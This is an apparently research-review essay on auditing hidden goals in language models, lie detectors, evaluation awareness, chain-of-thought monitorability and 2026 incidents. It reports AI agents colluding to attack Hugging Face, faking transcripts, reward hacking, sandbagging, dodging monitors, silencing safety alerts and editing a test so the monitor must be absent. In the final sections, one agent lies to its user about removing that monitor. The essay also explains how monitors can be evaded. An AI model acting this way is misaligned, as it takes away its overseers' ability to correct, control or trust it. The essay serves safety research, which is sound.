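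Text completion, the best tool, succeeded mainly on the models trained on documents. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with milder concealment training and 82.6% on those with the stronger kind. Its overall rate of 58% implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool probably benefited from how the researchers implanted the behaviour, because a model trained on documents may well produce similar text when it continues a plain-text passage.

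The white-box tools also did best on the easiest models. They included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer favours. On models that were trained on documents and then given milder concealment training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training. On models with stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

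The models hardest to audit were those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools lowered the investigator's success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

AuditBench therefore makes white-box access look less useful than the original game did. But its investigators could not search the training data, and searching that data had helped auditors win the original game. The best black-box tools also need to prefill the model's answers or turn off the chat format, and a company that sells access to a model may not let outsiders do either.

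### Why good tools didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by giving the tool's output directly to a model that guessed the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the investigator, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the investigator underused its tools. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The second model helped by writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returning all the replies.

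Tools could also distract the investigator. When it read Petri's summaries, it ran only about a third as many tests of its own, and in half of those runs it used those tests to follow up ideas from Petri, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models report misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

Even relevant evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for the cheating.

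A more capable investigator might make better use of such hints, and even this one did in some cases. It discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. Text completion with the second model's help did slightly better, succeeding in 15.

### Training a model to confess

Auditors might need fewer tools if they could make models more likely to report their own goals. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. None of the examples mentioned hidden goals.

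The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors but use only American Airlines, even though that cost far more. Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted having one, and its answers had an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). When asked follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

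The training made the model more honest about its objectives, but no less likely to complete them. When it confessed, it also described its instructions whether or not it had carried them out. Mohsin and Rahman found the same limitation in collusion probes.

A bigger limitation is that every secret objective was in the prompt, where the model could read it. A model that acquired a goal in training may be unable to describe it, even if it is honest. In AuditBench, before concealment training, models trained on descriptions of their behaviour confessed more than five times as often as models trained only on demonstrations of it, which suggests that this matters. An accidental goal is probably more like the demonstrated behaviour, since nobody writes a description of it for the model to learn from.

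*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a fuller confession. In response to a general statement about reflecting honestly on its training, a model described biases in its reward model and a "hidden objective" of avoiding that subject. An auditor can check an answer like this, and the false admissions under honesty steering are a good reason to do so.

### Lie detectors and trained denials

If a model keeps denying its goal, an auditor can try to detect the lie. Testing a detection method requires models that really are lying, and a model trained to say something false may not be. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined seven families of test models in *Did you lie?* and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they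 supposedly concealed.

They therefore trained 13 models to use a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model's hidden belief was that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it answered that it had no information.

The researchers tried two probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. When a prompt told models to lie, the three detectors had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 trained models, the figures fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but this test favoured it because the researchers had selected training examples in which the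 reasoning revealed the belief.

Some of the drop came from badly placed thresholds. One probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.52 on the trained models, but its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still contained useful information. Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' strategic-deception probe. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

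In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that their probes were highly effective in the setting where Cooney's had failed. In their comparison of identical true and false denials, the best probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney's probes each read a single layer and were trained on less varied data. Cooney and colleagues had suggested using probes that read several layers, as the newer one does, so the two results are reasonably consistent. But the newer probes had missed the Bird Labs model's lie to free users, so an auditor couldn't treat a low score as proof that a denial was honest.

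### The traces that implanting leaves behind

Implanted goals may also be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other training had altered in narrow ways, for example to believe false facts about baking or to give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the new training. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

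δ = average of (h after training − h before training)

where h is the activation vector in a middle layer. If the training had no effect on unrelated text, δ would be zero.

δ showed what the training had been about. When the researchers converted the baking model's δ into words, they got "culinary", and when they added a multiple of it to the model's activations, the model wrote text like its training data. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and its δ converted to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

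An agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both versions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. With δ alone, the agent did so for 82%. An agent with 50 prompts but no δ did so for 39%.

The trace probably arises because all the training examples shared a theme, so the model could fit them better by always keeping that theme active. When Minder and colleagues removed the δ direction, the models did worse on their training examples, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. With equal amounts of unrelated text and training documents, no agent reliably identified even the subject, although some models also learned the false facts less well.

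Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so a hidden goal that came from such training might be much harder to find with this method. The method also needs a version of the model from before the goal appeared, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Goals that nobody planted

Auditors want to know how often they would find a goal that arose in ordinary training. Their success rate on implanted goals is probably higher, because implanting a goal leaves traces and the training documents helped text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely.

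Some implanted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones, though, because they are weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in the other six may have failed because the behaviour is so weak.

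A clean audit is much weaker evidence when a hidden goal is hard to find. Suppose again that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal and that audits raise no false alarms. If the goal is as easy to find as those in AuditBench's models trained on documents, where the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.5%. If it is as hard to find as those in the hardest models, where the average success rate was 22.2%, the chance falls only to 8%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a natural goal.

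Researchers can't settle whether auditors can find hidden goals by scoring audits of ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain what those models are hiding, if anything. AuditBench implants known behaviours in models, but it counts some real discoveries as failures. Llama had quirks before the researchers trained it, and an investigator that reports one of those instead of the implanted behaviour gets no credit.

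Open-ended audits have nevertheless turned up behaviors that nobody planted. Anthropic's conversation agent found that Claude 4 models tended to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". In the sabotage game, one of the two harmless models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Neither finding is evidence of a lasting hidden goal, and the findings don't show how much the auditors missed.

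Audits of unmodified models also show how much the result can depend on the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to audit Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and told the auditing model which behaviour to look for. One was reward hacking, defined here as using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Judges scored this behaviour from 1 to 10.

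When the auditor also received records of the target's performance on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the summary of the benchmark paper produced most of the same increase, so the increase seems to have come mainly from a better idea of what to test. Giving the auditor a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic lowered scores in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8.

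Researchers could compare these set-ups by planting a behaviour in a model and checking which set-up finds it. With an ordinary model, a low score could mean that the model rarely cheats or that the auditor staged the wrong scenario. Slater and colleagues recommend careful pilot tests before relying on such scores. An auditor could also vary the set-up and investigate the worst behaviour that any version produces, because even one clear case of sabotage matters more than a low average score.

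## Whether the evidence holds once models know about the checks

A behavioural audit can find only what a model does during testing. A model that recognizes the test may behave differently in real use, and Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that more tests of the same kind may never reveal this. Monitors have a similar weakness, because an agent that knows about a monitor may try to evade it, and training may teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

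### How often models recognize a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness from a model's chain of thought. A second model reads the reasoning and flags each transcript in which the first model writes that it may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of flagged transcripts rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run.

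Newer figures are higher. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples.

How often a model mentions a test depends heavily on the kind of test. Apollo uses staged scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. OpenAI also had Astra continue real coding sessions by its staff, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of these runs, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2.8%. In the original sessions, which came from a mix of models, the rate was 0.76%.

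To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of sessions and asked which one was real. Sol picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was close to real use but not identical.

These counts include only cases in which a model writes down that it recognizes a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. That weakens one of OpenAI's reassurances about Astra. In the simulated coding sessions, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every case in which either model had mentioned a test. But the second figure still includes any cases in which Astra recognized the test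 without writing that down.

Apollo was more cautious about its own results, although they looked very good. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra so often recognized the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

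Recognizing a test can also make behaviour worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges that seemed to give it internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source projects that were not part of the challenge. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the target is fake, these results are much weaker evidence about real use. But the Institute notes that in earlier incidents, before taking unauthorized actions, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated. A model that readily assumes it is being tested could therefore do real harm by mistake.

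A model may remark that it is being tested without acting on that belief. OpenAI uses a stricter category, "oversight gaming", for runs in which the model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored seems to lead to the behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement doesn't establish causation, because a monitor makes it by interpreting the chain of thought.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

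Researchers can get causal evidence by changing the activations. As with a simple probe, they compare average activations on texts that look like tests and on similar texts that don't, which gives a direction v that roughly represents "this is a test". While the model takes a test, they replace each activation vector h with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets how strongly they suppress the representation. If the model then misbehaves more, recognizing the test was probably part of the reason for its good behaviour. In the blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a similar intervention raised the rate of attempted blackmail from zero to 7%.

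Suppressing models' awareness of being tested has had milder effects on later Claude models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression made that model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. Notes by hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describe a similar pattern for Claude Mythos Preview, with little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Anthropic reported a slightly larger effect on deception in Claude Opus 4.7, but called the overall effect modest.

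Anthropic gives two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may help with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use and the protection would remain. Thezvi says it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. One could apply the suppression to realistic harmful requests that the model doesn't identify as tests. If the model still became more compliant, the suppressed direction would have to represent something besides being tested.

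Changing activations can also alter behaviour just by disrupting the network, so researchers need to compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Mohsin and Rahman made this kind of comparison when they erased their probe's direction.

A test is harder to interpret when trying to suppress the model's awareness of being tested doesn't change its behaviour. According to thezvi, Anthropic's intervention made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but in some conditions had little effect on its unspoken recognition of them. If a model still knows it is being tested, unchanged behaviour isn't evidence that it would behave the same way without knowing.

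### Telling agents about the monitor

Mohsin and Rahman also tested their collusion probe after telling every agent in their committees that a monitor was reading its messages and internal state. With the probe and its threshold unchanged, recall fell from 0.87 to 0.71. It fell to 0.55 when they also told the colluders to try to avoid detection. Most of the loss came from a drop in all agents' scores, which also nearly eliminated false alarms. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall.

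Suppose honest agents' scores average 0 and colluders' average 3.46, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and 87% recall. If a warning lowers every score by 1, recall at that threshold falls to 55% and false alarms fall to 0.04%. The AUROC stays at 0.99 because colluders still outscore honest agents just as often, and lowering the threshold to 1.33 brings recall back to 87%.

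According to Mohsin and Rahman, Das and colleagues (2026) had already found this pattern. When Das and colleagues warned colluders about a probe, the probe caught fewer of them at a fixed threshold, although its AUROC barely changed.

Resetting the threshold works if the honest agents' scores fall too. But if the colluders learned about the monitor and the honest agents didn't, only the colluders' scores might fall. In the example, the operator would then have to accept about 9% false alarms to get back to 87% recall. To reset the threshold, the operator also needs honest runs by agents that know as much about the monitor as the current ones do. Since Mohsin and Rahman's probe mostly detects that an agent has received a secret instruction, their result doesn't show that a warned agent's decision to collude would still be detectable.

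Monitors that read only the chain of thought may be easier to evade, because a model can write less or describe a harmful step in innocent terms. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to attack a decoy system, which it rarely did without instructions. When the prompt didn't mention a monitor, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor's recall dropped substantially, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings came with no written reasoning. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every attack.

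### Training pressure on written reasoning

During training, a model can also learn to hide its reasoning without anyone telling it about a monitor. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on coding tasks and often revealed its intention to cheat in its chain of thought. When they penalized reasoning that revealed this intention, the model learned to hide it and kept cheating. Cheating still earned a reward, and the model could avoid the penalty by changing only what it wrote.

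OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders, the models that score runs during training, from seeing the chain of thought, but it has disclosed that graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. It presented evidence that this didn't damage monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

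Even without such grading, training might make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, reduced this control. But in Astra, control increased during that stage.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

When it released Astra, OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to Sol. To measure this, it had Astra do a task and then asked a monitor running on Sol a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, OpenAI slipped a hint into the task and asked whether it had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra had taken, or a property of the result, such as whether Astra had cheated. OpenAI repeated the tests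 with monitors that could see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both, and scored each monitor by

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths, and monitors that read everything also generally scored lower on Astra. Monitors that read only actions scored higher on Astra. In one test, this was because Astra was worse than Sol at hiding the confidential figures it had taken, not because it tried less to hide them.

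Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in a test of destructive actions and in one about health questions. In those tests, OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the change.

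OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also tested abilities that could help a model evade monitors.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in the Institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning (Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
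| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a reasoning monitor when the model was told to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The third row affects the basic case for chain-of-thought monitoring, which is that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down. That still seems true, but a task now has to be harder before it applies. The Institute warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. The Institute also didn't test whether Astra could get past a monitor.

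The last row comes from a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, on which both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. Reading a model's actions helps little here, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, which reads the full record, caught almost none of the deliberate wrong answers from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

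Sabotage was easier to catch. OpenAI told Astra to do a real coding task while secretly disabling a monitor or moving protected model weights. A specialized monitor that read the full record caught nearly every successful attempt at sabotage, but OpenAI's live system sometimes flagged the sabotage at too low a priority to page the security team, which could delay the response.

### Does Astra need to write down what it hides?

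OpenAI finds some reassurance in a test where Astra had to secretly solve a maths problem during a software task and hide the answer in its code. Astra can solve these problems only with 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. It could solve them during the task, but a monitor told to look for irrelevant maths always detected it. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

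The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference. It argues that an agent could write down the innocent parts of a harmful plan and leave the incriminating part unwritten, just as someone planning a revolution could use a notebook that the secret police read if they wrote down only useful facts such as train times. This is a good objection, because the maths test had no innocent part to write down. Any maths was a sign of the secret task, and the monitor knew to look for it.

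The post also argues that greater capability can't explain the whole decline. From Astra's general ability, the post's author would have expected it to solve five-to-nine-minute maths problems without written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 case for chain-of-thought monitoring, instead attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence and rules out both direct training pressure on the reasoning and changes to the model's architecture. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant pressure of that kind, but is still investigating why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning.

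Some people suspect Astra's architecture because it is a looped transformer, which can pass information through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. A 100-layer model that ran half its layers twice could chain 150 layers of processing without writing anything. Astra reportedly uses only a little looping. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI has released much of its test suite, which would let other developers report comparable scores.

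Lower monitorability also makes some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulated coding sessions by having a monitor judge the chain of thought. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, but a model that writes less about its actions could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Tests that check actions directly don't have this problem. In one such test, which used very hard cybersecurity tasks, Sol attacked a decoy system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

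Monitorability tests can be misleading for the same reason. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable on a set of impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating than when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable. The same instructions made little difference for Sol. A model could also write unusually candid reasoning during the test to gain more freedom later, although Astra seemed unable to become more monitorable when asked.

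OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident in its current monitors. It is looking into monitors that read activations and into training models to confess, and has committed not to accept a decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Activation monitors have been tested less against this kind of pressure. Mohsin and Rahman told their agents to evade the probe but did not train them to do so, which they leave for future work. They also cite a finding that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade probes, which would be a problem for any monitor that depends on the model representing its behaviour as wrong.

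## What monitoring found when agents coordinated unprompted in 2026

Most of the collusion experiments described so far used a handful of agents that researchers had told to collude. In July 2026, a much larger group began to collude without being told to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when about 1,200 agents it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Over five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

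Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For the second, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove confidential details, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

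### How the agents came to work together

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". No OpenAI model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for other ways to pass. They had no internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal store. One agent noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could see the folders' names, so it put a request for help in a name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

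The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag without hacking anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way, so they put most of their effort into finding ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face began largely as a search for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

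The coordination was fairly sophisticated. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

This is collusion in the sense used here. It is emergent because no person told the agents to cooperate, although OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool and thinks the habit spread from there to improvised channels. It is less clear whether this was also secret collusion. The agents tried hard to deceive the scorer and often tried to get around automated security checks, but their reasoning rarely mentioned hiding anything from people.

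### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on using the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
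| July 5 | An alert followed the collapse of the software store | Staff found that agents had taken control of the store, and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and stopped the running ExploitGym tests |
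| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies compared records and linked the cases |

Hugging Face therefore disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The alert on July 19 came from separate activity, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Linking the attack to OpenAI's agents required records from both companies. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

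The June 27 warning is the most instructive because the alarm worked and investigators correctly identified the message board, but the response failed. This matches one of the four failures METR has described, in which a human reviewer wrongly clears an action. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know on July 5 and 6 that the board existed or understand why it mattered. The rebuilt store fixed the flaw the agents had used, but within two days they found another way to leave each other messages.

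### Nobody was watching the reasoning

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but it used them mainly on its staff's coding work and not on these tests. The tools that raised the alarms in June and July checked for signs of a break-in, such as network scans and odd requests for access.

A monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have found many warning signs. Agents were often excited when they wrote about discovering the board, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer's code or other information about the scorer, but the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

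The messages were in abbreviated English, not a secret code. They were hard to follow without context but readable enough to show that agents were sharing ways to cheat, so techniques for detecting steganography would have added little. OpenAI needed to know that the channel existed and to have something read it.

Collusion on this scale also reduces the base-rate problem, in which most alarms are false because the event is rare. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 30,000, of which 1,200 colluded and the rest did nothing wrong, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 1,080 colluders and 288 innocent agents, so about 79% of its alarms would be real. But a 1% false-alarm rate might be optimistic in a hacking test, where every agent is supposed to be attacking something and the monitor would have to distinguish attacks on the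 target OpenAI had approved from attacks on other targets.

The July case is therefore strong evidence that monitoring coverage failed, but it provides little evidence about how well reasoning monitors work on less candid agents. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, writes shorter chains of thought and controls them better.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Its evidence for this is mixed. The filters that block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged these runs, but they would presumably have flagged honest attempts at the task too, since the task was to hack something. OpenAI switches the filters off in such tests to measure what a model can do.

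OpenAI's results for "auto-review" are more relevant. In this system, a second model checks any tool call that needs special permissions before it runs. OpenAI applied auto-review to some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI also found that its usual product instructions and software reduced agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of the original rate. These safeguards could have prevented much of the attack, but they aren't a form of detection. Both results are preliminary.

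OpenAI also claims that the reasoning monitors it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI had improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after learning what the agents did, and an incident is easier to catch once it has been studied. The claim also does not cover false alarms. The team would soon start ignoring a monitor that paged it about hundreds of legitimate hacking runs each day.

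An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June no one did. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Transcripts that record things that didn't happen

Much of what is known about the attack comes from transcripts, some of which are false in places. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made the record of its actions differ from what its machine did. The agents always gave the imagined scorer as their reason for tampering, and every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They couldn't rule out having missed more careful falsifications, which would be harder to notice.

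OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with Wijk and colleagues' finding of false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

The usual advice to keep the main log where agents can't reach it still holds. Many agents wanted to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, and the investigators found no case where one succeeded. But even a secure log can contain false results if an agent controls the machine that reports the results of commands. An investigator therefore needs some evidence that didn't pass through that machine, such as network records or the records of whoever was on the other end. The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's lists of credentials was evidence of this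 kind.

The agents' reasoning was more reliable evidence than the record of their actions. Agents had to take visible steps to set up a falsification, and they often described in their reasoning what they were doing. A search for agents that planned to manipulate their own chain of thought to fool the scorer found none. But a chain of thought is trustworthy in this way only while agents don't expect a grader to read it.

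Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits. Their first scan for deception missed the falsified results. The investigators noticed some during follow-up work and then ran a scan designed to find them. The first scan was a failure of method, unlike OpenAI's failure to monitor the reasoning in July, because the model had the evidence but did not identify it.

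Sol was also an awkward choice of reader, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They never caught it lying to them but couldn't rule it out. They had few alternatives to using it, because people could not have read that much text in the time available.

### Why no agent told a person

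Drexler's argument that a large conspiracy of AI systems would be fragile relies on some member being willing to expose it. In the July transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. If 1,200 agents each had even a 0.25% chance of alerting a human, independently of the others, there would be a 95% chance of at least one report.

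The 1,200 agents were far from independent, however. About 95% of them ran on the same internal research model, so their silence is closer to one observation than to 1,200. They also had no obvious way to report anything. One agent considered notifying somebody but noted that there was no user to notify. Others raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as the authority.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated joined in, but some agents showed restraint. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

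Agents behaved differently in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, where a cheat spread through the group and other agents reported it. This is less clearly collusion than the July case, because agents can copy a cheat without agreeing to use it. Still, the contrast suggests that reports from other agents are worth collecting, and giving every agent a way to contact a person would take little effort.

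### Agents that switched off their own monitoring

By September, OpenAI was extending its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to much more of its work. In October, it disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened that monitoring during ordinary engineering jobs. The cases date from October 3 and 6, and OpenAI described them on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

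Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* gives the fuller account. In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn staff feedback from Slack, a workplace chat service, into test tasks, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor stalled, the agent first decided that this instruction didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent it had started to help with the work agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and ordered the alerts turned off, and the subagent emptied the list of people who received them. The monitor kept recording problems but no longer alerted anyone. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

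In the second case, GPT-6 Astra was copying part of one program into another. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents then took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked Astra directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

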